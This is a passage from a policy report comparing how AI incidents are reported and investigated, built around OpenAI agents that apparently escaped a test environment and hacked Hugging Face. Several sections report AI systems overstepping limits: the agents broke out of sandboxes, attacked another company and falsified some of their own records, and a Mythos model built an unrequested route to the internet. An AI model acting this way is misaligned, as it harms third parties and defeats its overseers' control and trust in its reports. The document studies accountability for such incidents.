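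Whether OpenAI should have foreseen the attack is harder to decide. Jackson and Ford (2026) stress in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that the company missed several chances to notice the agents' activity, beginning in late May. OpenAI could reply that a few messages between agents gave no warning that hundreds of them would attack another company. The staff messages from May to July would help settle this.

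Companies often share responsibility for an incident. Suppose an agent in a hospital changes a patient's dose and the patient dies. If the developer had advised that a nurse approve every change and the hospital turned that step off, investigators should look most closely at the hospital's decision. If the developer knew that the agent sometimes skipped the approval step and sold it anyway, they should concentrate on the developer. If a nurse approved the dose but had to check four hundred recommendations in a shift, they should look beyond the nurse. The NTSB did this in Tempe when it examined why the operator's attention had lapsed.

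Investigators can trace a decision to a person without finding a crime. The Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI in September that the break-ins "could be considered a federal crime". But the main American hacking statute generally requires a person to have gained access knowingly or intentionally, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone at OpenAI wanted the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems. A negligence claim would not require that intention.

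The result could differ after a death, because a company in Britain can commit corporate manslaughter. The offence requires that a gross breach of the company's duty of care caused the death, and that the way senior managers organised its activities was a substantial element in the breach. Prosecutors do not have to prove that one person was guilty of the whole failure, so the offence suits AI incidents better than one that depends on a single employee's state of mind. They would still have to prove that the company fell far below the standard required of it.

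### Proposals for an AI investigator

In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, proposed an independent agency to investigate the root causes of significant AI incidents and recommend safety measures. CSET based the idea on transport, where investigation boards identify causes that regulators can then address. It contrasted this with healthcare, where voluntary reporting had missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare.

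The Hugging Face attack made the idea more urgent. In July, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* (Branch, 2026) called for an immediate congressional investigation. After the outside researchers' report came out, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, argued in the Guardian that no government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the attack's technical facts and OpenAI's conduct (quoted in Common Dreams, *'Urgency Is Real'*).

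Arnold and Llerena want a federal body modelled on the NTSB. It could compel documents and testimony, employ specialists who can examine AI systems, and work with outside groups such as METR. To protect developers, it would open an investigation only after a clear trigger and limit the inquiry to that incident. The law would protect some confidential information, and one agency would have priority so that companies did not face overlapping inquiries.

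Their proposal would remedy the main defects of the OpenAI inquiry, but two of its protections need care. If "bound to the incident" meant only the days of an attack, investigators could not examine the preceding months of training or earlier warnings. Giving one agency priority should not delay a criminal investigation or exclude a family. The American rule that lets the FBI take the lead after a suspected crime, while the NTSB continues its work, would be a reasonable starting point.

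A more modest proposal was written for Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which lets companies test AI products with some exemptions from state rules. StateScoop's *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?* describes the proposal, a guide that Michelle Sipics wrote at the Aspen Policy Academy, a training programme. Under the guide, officials, developers and industry experts would jointly investigate cases in which generative AI caused harm, to find root causes, not to enforce rules. Participating companies would sign a pledge to publish the findings.

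Utah could try this quickly, and officials might learn how to run an investigation before they face a serious incident. But it would be a weak basis for investigating a death, because a pledge does not give investigators the power to compel evidence. The office that granted a company its exemption could also be among those at fault, so it would struggle to pass the independence test. Sipics herself thought a federal version was still "a ways off".

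### Objections to a permanent investigator

The Tempe investigation is some evidence against the common objection that a government agency could never keep up with the technology. The NTSB reconstructed the decisions of a proprietary experimental system second by second. Public investigators also bring in specialists when they need them, as the AAIB did at Shoreham when it had the Royal Air Force's aviation medicine centre analyse the pilot's actions. Frontier models are harder to explain than Uber's software was, but much of an investigation concerns warnings, permissions and staffing, which experienced accident investigators already understand.

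But a single AI agency would know little about hospitals or power stations. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, inspectors will be able to assist the bodies that investigate air, sea and rail accidents. An AI investigator could likewise lend specialists to the existing investigator when a patient or a train passenger dies, and lead the inquiry itself when a model escapes from a laboratory.

Cost is a more serious problem for a small state than for the United States, where the NTSB's annual budget is around $140 million. Computing alone can be expensive, and Perrigo (2026), in *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, reported the outside researchers' warning that accepting free computing from OpenAI could weaken the investigation. A public agency would need its own computing budget or a levy on developers that no single company could withhold. It could save money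 by investigating only selected incidents, as the NTSB does with road crashes, provided that the police still looked into every suspicious death. Under the Norfolk ruling, later inquiries could also save money because they need not repeat technical work that an independent body has done properly.

A permanent agency may also come to see matters as the industry does. Its staff would depend on developers' engineers for help, and some would hope to work for those companies later. The NTSB's rules on parties reduce this risk, but a company's engineers may still influence which technical explanations investigators consider. Separation from the regulator matters as well. The NTSB could criticise both federal and state authorities over Tempe because it answered to neither. Britain's inspectors of self-driving vehicles will be civil servants appointed by the minister whose department authorises the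 vehicles. They may still be sufficiently independent, since English courts regard the AAIB as independent even though it is also part of the Department for Transport. But if the department's decision to authorise a vehicle were in question, someone else should examine it.

The strongest objection is about candour. OpenAI's staff spoke openly to researchers the company had invited, and they might say much less to an official with a subpoena. In the Shoreham case, the British Airline Pilots Association gave evidence that pilots might be inhibited in what they say and do in an emergency if the police could obtain cockpit recordings.

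The size of this effect is uncertain. The High Court noted a Canadian case, *Société Air France v NAV Canada* (2010), in which the trial judge had received no evidence that disclosing a cockpit recording would have a chilling effect. Candour also matters less for machine records, because an engineer's fear of prosecution does not make them less accurate. A developer could record less in response, but a legal duty to keep logs would limit this. Employees would have less to fear from interviews if their statements received the protection that Hill's did. Some would still stay silent on their lawyers' advice, but a safety agency with the power to compel answers could require them to speak.

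## What present incident reporting delivers by comparison

Most AI incident schemes in operation in December 2026 only collect reports to an authority or a database that something happened. They do not include an investigation of how it happened and who was responsible, which often uses evidence that the company involved would not have volunteered. In California, for example, a developer can meet its reporting duty by giving the date, a short description, its reasons for thinking the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of the model.

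A company's incident report can still trigger a state's duty to investigate. This helps only if the regulator that receives the report passes it to the police or another body that can act on it before the company deletes the logs.

CSET divides incident reporting into mandatory reports that companies must file by law, voluntary reports that an authority encourages, and citizen reports from the public, journalists and watchdogs. It finds that each type has gaps when used alone, and recommends a national system that combines all three and sets the minimum information every report must include.

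### Public databases

The AI Incident Database, a public website run by a non-profit, has collected reports since 2020. Anyone can submit a news story or other account of an event in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did. Editors review the submissions and group accounts of the same event. By mid-2026 the database held roughly 1,600 incidents. Reporting is voluntary, and the editors cannot demand evidence from companies.

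The OECD runs a monitor that uses software to find and classify AI incidents in news reports worldwide, along with hazards, meaning events that could plausibly lead to harm. In February 2025 it published a common reporting framework with 29 items, seven of which every report should contain. Each government decides whether to use the framework and who must report. If many governments used it, police in Lyon investigating a death linked to a chatbot could more easily find similar deaths elsewhere. CSET warned that separate state or industry schemes would probably produce data too inconsistent for that kind of comparison.

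These databases can help an investigator show that a danger was foreseeable. If a dozen entries describe chatbots encouraging suicide, a developer can hardly claim that the risk was unknown. The databases are much less useful for explaining a particular death, because most entries rely on press reports and contain no logs. They also miss incidents that nobody has made public.

### What companies disclose by choice

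According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI disclosed a separate incident on 20 July 2026, the day before it announced its role in the Hugging Face attack. Another unreleased model had escaped its test environment and posted on the code-sharing site GitHub. KQED also describes an April test in which a researcher asked an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model to escape from a sealed-off system and send a message. The model did so, then also built itself a route to the wider internet.

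No law required the companies to tell the public about any of this. When KQED published its article, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had disclosed such failures. Meta disclosed a testing incident of its own in August. The other developers may have had no incidents, failed to notice them, or kept quiet, and outsiders cannot tell which.

A company that discloses by choice also decides what to include and when. OpenAI did not set out the warnings its staff had received in May and June until its report of 26 August. The incidents these companies disclosed voluntarily were security failures in which nobody died. In the chatbot cases, bereaved parents had to search a phone or go to court to find the messages a model had sent their child.

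### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, and ensure that they do not hack into other systems in unintended ways. An internal team should check that these controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator should assess them independently. An independent committee of the board should receive reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and make sure the company fixes any problems.

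The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The accord set no dates, but the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. By 31 December 2026 they are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce how they will introduce the technical controls, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim to" have a board committee review compliance by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no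 deadline for finishing their work.

None of the four layers requires a company to report an incident to the government or the public, or anyone to investigate one. An auditor could still prevent some incidents. A competent one might have noticed before July that OpenAI's package service gave agents a way out of their test environment. If someone later died, a prosecutor could demand the auditor's reports to the board, which could show what the directors knew. But each company will choose and pay its own auditor, so a state could not treat the auditor's account of a death as independent.

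### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026 to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a scale that only the most advanced models reach. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

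Developers and the public can submit reports through a confidential portal on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Cal OES must review developers' reports and may review those from the public. SB 53 does not require it to investigate, and gives it no power to demand logs or question staff. Cal OES or the Attorney General may pass reports to other authorities after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security.

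The incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 1 January 2027 the office must produce a yearly report, but it can contain only anonymised and aggregated information. The state could therefore hold a report on a person's death and not let the family read it. If a European state relied on this procedure, it would have much the same problem with public scrutiny as the United Kingdom had in *McKerr*.

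Under SB 53, the Attorney General can sue a developer that fails to report for up to $1 million per violation, but only if the developer and its affiliates have annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller companies that train frontier models have the same duty to report, but the law sets no fine if they fail to do so.

### Why SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face attack

Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state considered the attack below SB 53's reporting threshold. The reason is the law's definition of a critical safety incident, which has four alternative grounds.

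| Ground in SB 53 | Application to the Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or removal, results in death or bodily injury | The published accounts mention no injuries |
| Harm results when a catastrophic risk becomes real | The agents' conduct fits, but the harm was too small |
| Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody was reportedly hurt |
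| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

A catastrophic risk under SB 53 is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done something on a short list, which includes carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evading its developer's control, both of which OpenAI's agents did. Property includes intangible property, so the private code the agents downloaded might count, but nothing in the published accounts suggests a loss close to $1 billion.

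The ground on deception is the only one that requires no harm. It is also the only one that excludes behaviour in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", which here means deceiving the developer. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skill, so the exclusion probably did not apply. KQED's statement that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running is broader than the text.

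OpenAI had better arguments than the exclusion. The agents falsified some of their own records but seldom thought about hiding from people, and OpenAI saw no tampering with the logs its monitors ultimately use. A lawyer could reasonably dispute whether the agents had deceived OpenAI to subvert its monitoring, and whether this demonstrated a greater risk of catastrophe.

The outside researchers learned of the successful falsification only in mid-August, so the state could not have considered this evidence when the attack became public unless OpenAI had already volunteered it. Reporting laws are generally weak in this respect because the developer decides whether its own incident qualifies, and the facts that would make it qualify may emerge only from an investigation the law does not require.

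SB 53 gives the state some other sources of information. Large developers must send it summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. Employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents may tell the Attorney General about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk before anyone has died, and their employer may not retaliate. A developer can also face a penalty for breaking its own published safety framework, even if the resulting incident was not reportable.

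SB 1047, an earlier bill by the same sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, would probably have covered the attack. The bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to report within 72 hours certain incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including a model acting autonomously without a user's request. In July 2026, Wiener told KQED that he still considered SB 53 a strong law. By September, according to Pho, he was saying that Newsom should have accepted the original version.

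OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes a September order that revived parts of the vetoed bill. However, a governor's order cannot change a statutory definition. In November, Ziosi et al. (2026) were still urging California, in the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

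SB 53 would also miss most of the deaths that human rights law requires states to investigate. A teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot is not a catastrophe on the scale of 50 deaths, and the developer could deny losing control of the model because it was answering questions as usual. The law is meant to warn the state about extreme risks, not to serve as a general system for reporting deaths.

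### New York's RAISE Act

Ziosi notes that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the legislature amended it early in 2026 to bring it closer to California's law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large frontier developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

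The shorter deadline would give investigators a better chance of saving evidence. But because the amended definition of an incident closely follows California's, an attack like the one on Hugging Face could fall outside this law too. A report also does not require the new office to investigate the cause.

### The EU's Article 73

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has a much lower threshold. It applies when a high-risk AI system directly or indirectly leads to a single death or serious harm to someone's health. It also covers serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights. The provider must notify the market surveillance authority (the national regulator for such products) in the country where the incident occurred.

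The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between its AI system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The report is normally due within 15 days of the provider learning of the incident, but within ten days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider can send an incomplete report first and add to it later. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider and the authority.

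The provider, which built the system, must then investigate its own product without delay, assess the risk and correct the problem. In *Ramsahai*, the police officer's colleagues did the first investigative work. By analogy, if a death required an independent investigation, a state could not rely on the provider's findings alone.

Article 73 gives the evidence some protection. Until the provider notifies the authority, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the notice, which can include ordering a dangerous product off the market. It can also examine documents and data, but Article 73 does not require it to establish the cause independently, involve the family or publish the provider's findings.

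The duty has little effect yet, because the main rules on high-risk systems do not start until December 2027 at the earliest. After that, it should cover a false face match by the police or a death caused by triage software. If the software is a medical device, the provider will generally report the death under medical device law instead. Self-driving cars fall mainly under the EU's separate vehicle rules, and an ordinary chatbot is not a high-risk system.

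### The EU's code for general-purpose models

A death involving a chatbot may be reportable under another part of the Act. Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. This duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026.

The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, sets out the details. Companies that sign it promise to send a first report within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm. They must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it.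 Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused in 2025, but Article 55 also binds companies that have not signed.

A report under the code should contain much more than California requires. It should describe the chain of events, the harm and the victims, and analyse the root cause, including the outputs that led to the incident and any safeguards that failed. It should also include any data the developer has on related near misses. The developer must keep the relevant documents for at least five years. If a developer followed the code after a user's suicide, the AI Office would have a useful account of the model's role, though the developer would have written it.

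The reporting deadline runs from when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement. In many chatbot deaths, that could be when the family complains or sues, months after the company deleted the conversation. The AI Office does not have to investigate each report, but it has strong powers to demand access to a model. The code gives families no right to see the reports and does not require anyone to publish them.

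The code may not have applied to the Hugging Face attack, because the Act may not cover models that escape during testing. A regulator would also have to decide whether the exposure of private data and credentials was serious enough to qualify.

### Bills in Congress

Two bills would create a federal duty to report. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face. According to PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026), companies would have seven days to notify the Department of Commerce of models that try to evade human oversight or bypass safeguards, unauthorised access to weights, and incidents involving possible chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber threats. The department would have to inform Congress of the most serious threats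 within 48 hours.

Moran described the bill as an early-warning mechanism. The bill would very probably have covered OpenAI's agents, which left their test environment and bypassed its controls.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. The bill would give developers of frontier models 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the Department of Commerce. Its definition of such an incident resembles California's, but developers would have to report unauthorised access to weights and loss of control even if nobody was hurt. On a natural reading, this would include a model's escape from its test environment.

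The bill also goes beyond reporting. Large developers would need an independent audit every year, and the largest would have to retain a licensed verification organisation, which would have 72 hours to alert the department to an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary of Commerce could then suspend a model's development or use, but the bill gives the department no power to compel testimony or subpoena records, including the suspended model's logs.

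The FRONTIER Act would also override state laws on incident reporting, including those of California and New York. Companies would not have to file several versions of the same report, but states could not add the investigation that the federal bill leaves out, at least if courts treated an investigation as part of incident reporting.

Congress had not enacted either bill by early December 2026. Both will lapse unless Congress passes them before its current term ends on 3 January 2027.

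### What voluntary reporting does better

Voluntary disclosure can come sooner than the law requires. If SB 53 had covered the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI would have had until early August to send the state a confidential report. It disclosed the attack publicly on 21 July. A company can warn others about a new danger before its lawyers have decided which statutory definition applies, and it can warn people in every country at once.

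Voluntary disclosure can also cover near misses that no law requires companies to report. By describing the Mythos test, Anthropic told other developers that a model might go beyond its test instructions, months before OpenAI's agents did so with real victims. If a law required reports of every near miss, companies might send thousands of trivial ones, or define their tests so narrowly that few events counted.

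Aviation offers the best evidence that voluntary reporting can be candid. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting system for pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers, and it has received more than two million reports. NASA removes names before sharing the information. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can normally avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, unless the event was an accident or involved a crime.

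The system works partly because a regulation limits the use of the reports for punishment and a separate agency investigates accidents with compulsory powers. AI engineers have no comparable protection. After OpenAI disclosed the attack, it received subpoenas from several states, and other companies could conclude that silence is safer. So far the evidence for this is mixed, since Anthropic disclosed its fourth case in September, after Alabama had served the first of those subpoenas.

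Even a full inquiry can succeed with voluntary cooperation. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which the US government set up in 2022, had no subpoena power. With Microsoft's cooperation, it still produced a detailed and highly critical report in 2024 on an intrusion into the company's email service. But the board existed only under an executive order, and in January 2025 the government dismissed its members while they were investigating a major attack on telephone companies.

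A sensible system would keep a protected channel for reporting near misses and require a report and an independent investigation after a death. Protecting an engineer who reports a near miss need not take anything from a bereaved family, but promising confidentiality after a death could.

### The schemes compared

The table compares the schemes with the requirements for an effective investigation after a death. A scheme scores 0 if it contributes little or nothing to a requirement, 1 if it partly meets it, and 2 if it largely meets it. A scheme that only requires notice scores at most 1 for promptness, because it doesn't require anyone to start investigating. The scores for the laws assume that those laws are in force and cover the incident. A total score would be misleading, because a serious failure on one requirement can make an investigation ineffective.

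The METR inquiry scores higher on publicity than any of the binding laws, but lower than the EU's rules on access to models. No scheme gives victims a meaningful role. METR's 2 for publicity is the most debatable score because OpenAI could redact the report, though the public still received detailed findings.

| Scheme | Independence | Records | Model access | Compulsion | Promptness | Victims | Publicity |
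|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | 1: outsiders run it but rely on others' accounts | 0: mostly press reports | 0: none | 0: none | 1: can list an event soon after the news breaks | 0: can submit reports but not obtain evidence | 2: entries are public |
| OECD monitor and framework | 1: an intergovernmental body runs it but relies on the press | 0: news stories and a template | 0: none | 0: governments may ignore the template | 1: software finds events once the press covers them | 0: no role | 2: the monitor is public |
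| Companies' own accounts | 0: the company judges itself | 1: the company holds the records but selects what to show | 1: it can rerun the model, but outsiders cannot check | 0: it may stay silent | 1: sometimes within days, sometimes never | 0: no right to information | 1: public, but the company chooses the contents |
| White House Accord | 1: an outside auditor, whom the company hires | 1: auditors assess controls, not particular incidents | 0: no stated right of access | 0: voluntary | 0: no deadline after an incident | 0: no role | 0: auditors report to the board |
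| EU Article 73 | 1: the provider investigates, and an authority can follow up | 1: limits changes to the system before notice | 1: authorities can see data, and source code in some cases | 1: enforceable, but only to apply the Act | 2: notice within 2 to 15 days, and an inquiry without delay | 0: no part in the provider's inquiry | 0: no duty to publish |
| EU Article 55 and the code | 1: the developer analyses the cause, and the AI Office can follow up | 1: root-cause analysis, with documents kept for five years | 2: the Commission can demand access to weights and run tests | 1: large fines, but only to apply the Act | 2: first report within 2 to 15 days, then regular updates | 0: no access to reports | 0: no duty to publish |
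| California's SB 53 | 0: the state reviews the developer's own account | 0: a short statement is enough | 0: none | 1: fines for large developers that fail to report | 1: 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent danger to life | 0: can submit a report but not read the developer's | 0: anonymised totals once a year |
| New York's RAISE Act | 0: the state depends on the developer's own account | 0: a notice, not the underlying logs | 0: none | 1: fines for failing to report | 1: 72 hours, but only for notice | 0: no role in any follow-up | 0: no duty to publish each report |
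| METR inquiry at OpenAI | 1: no fee, but OpenAI controlled the scope and redactions | 1: about 1,300 transcripts, which OpenAI selected | 0: the main attacking model was unavailable | 0: OpenAI could refuse any request | 2: started ten days after OpenAI's alert | 0: the terms were between the researchers and OpenAI | 2: a detailed public report, with some redactions |
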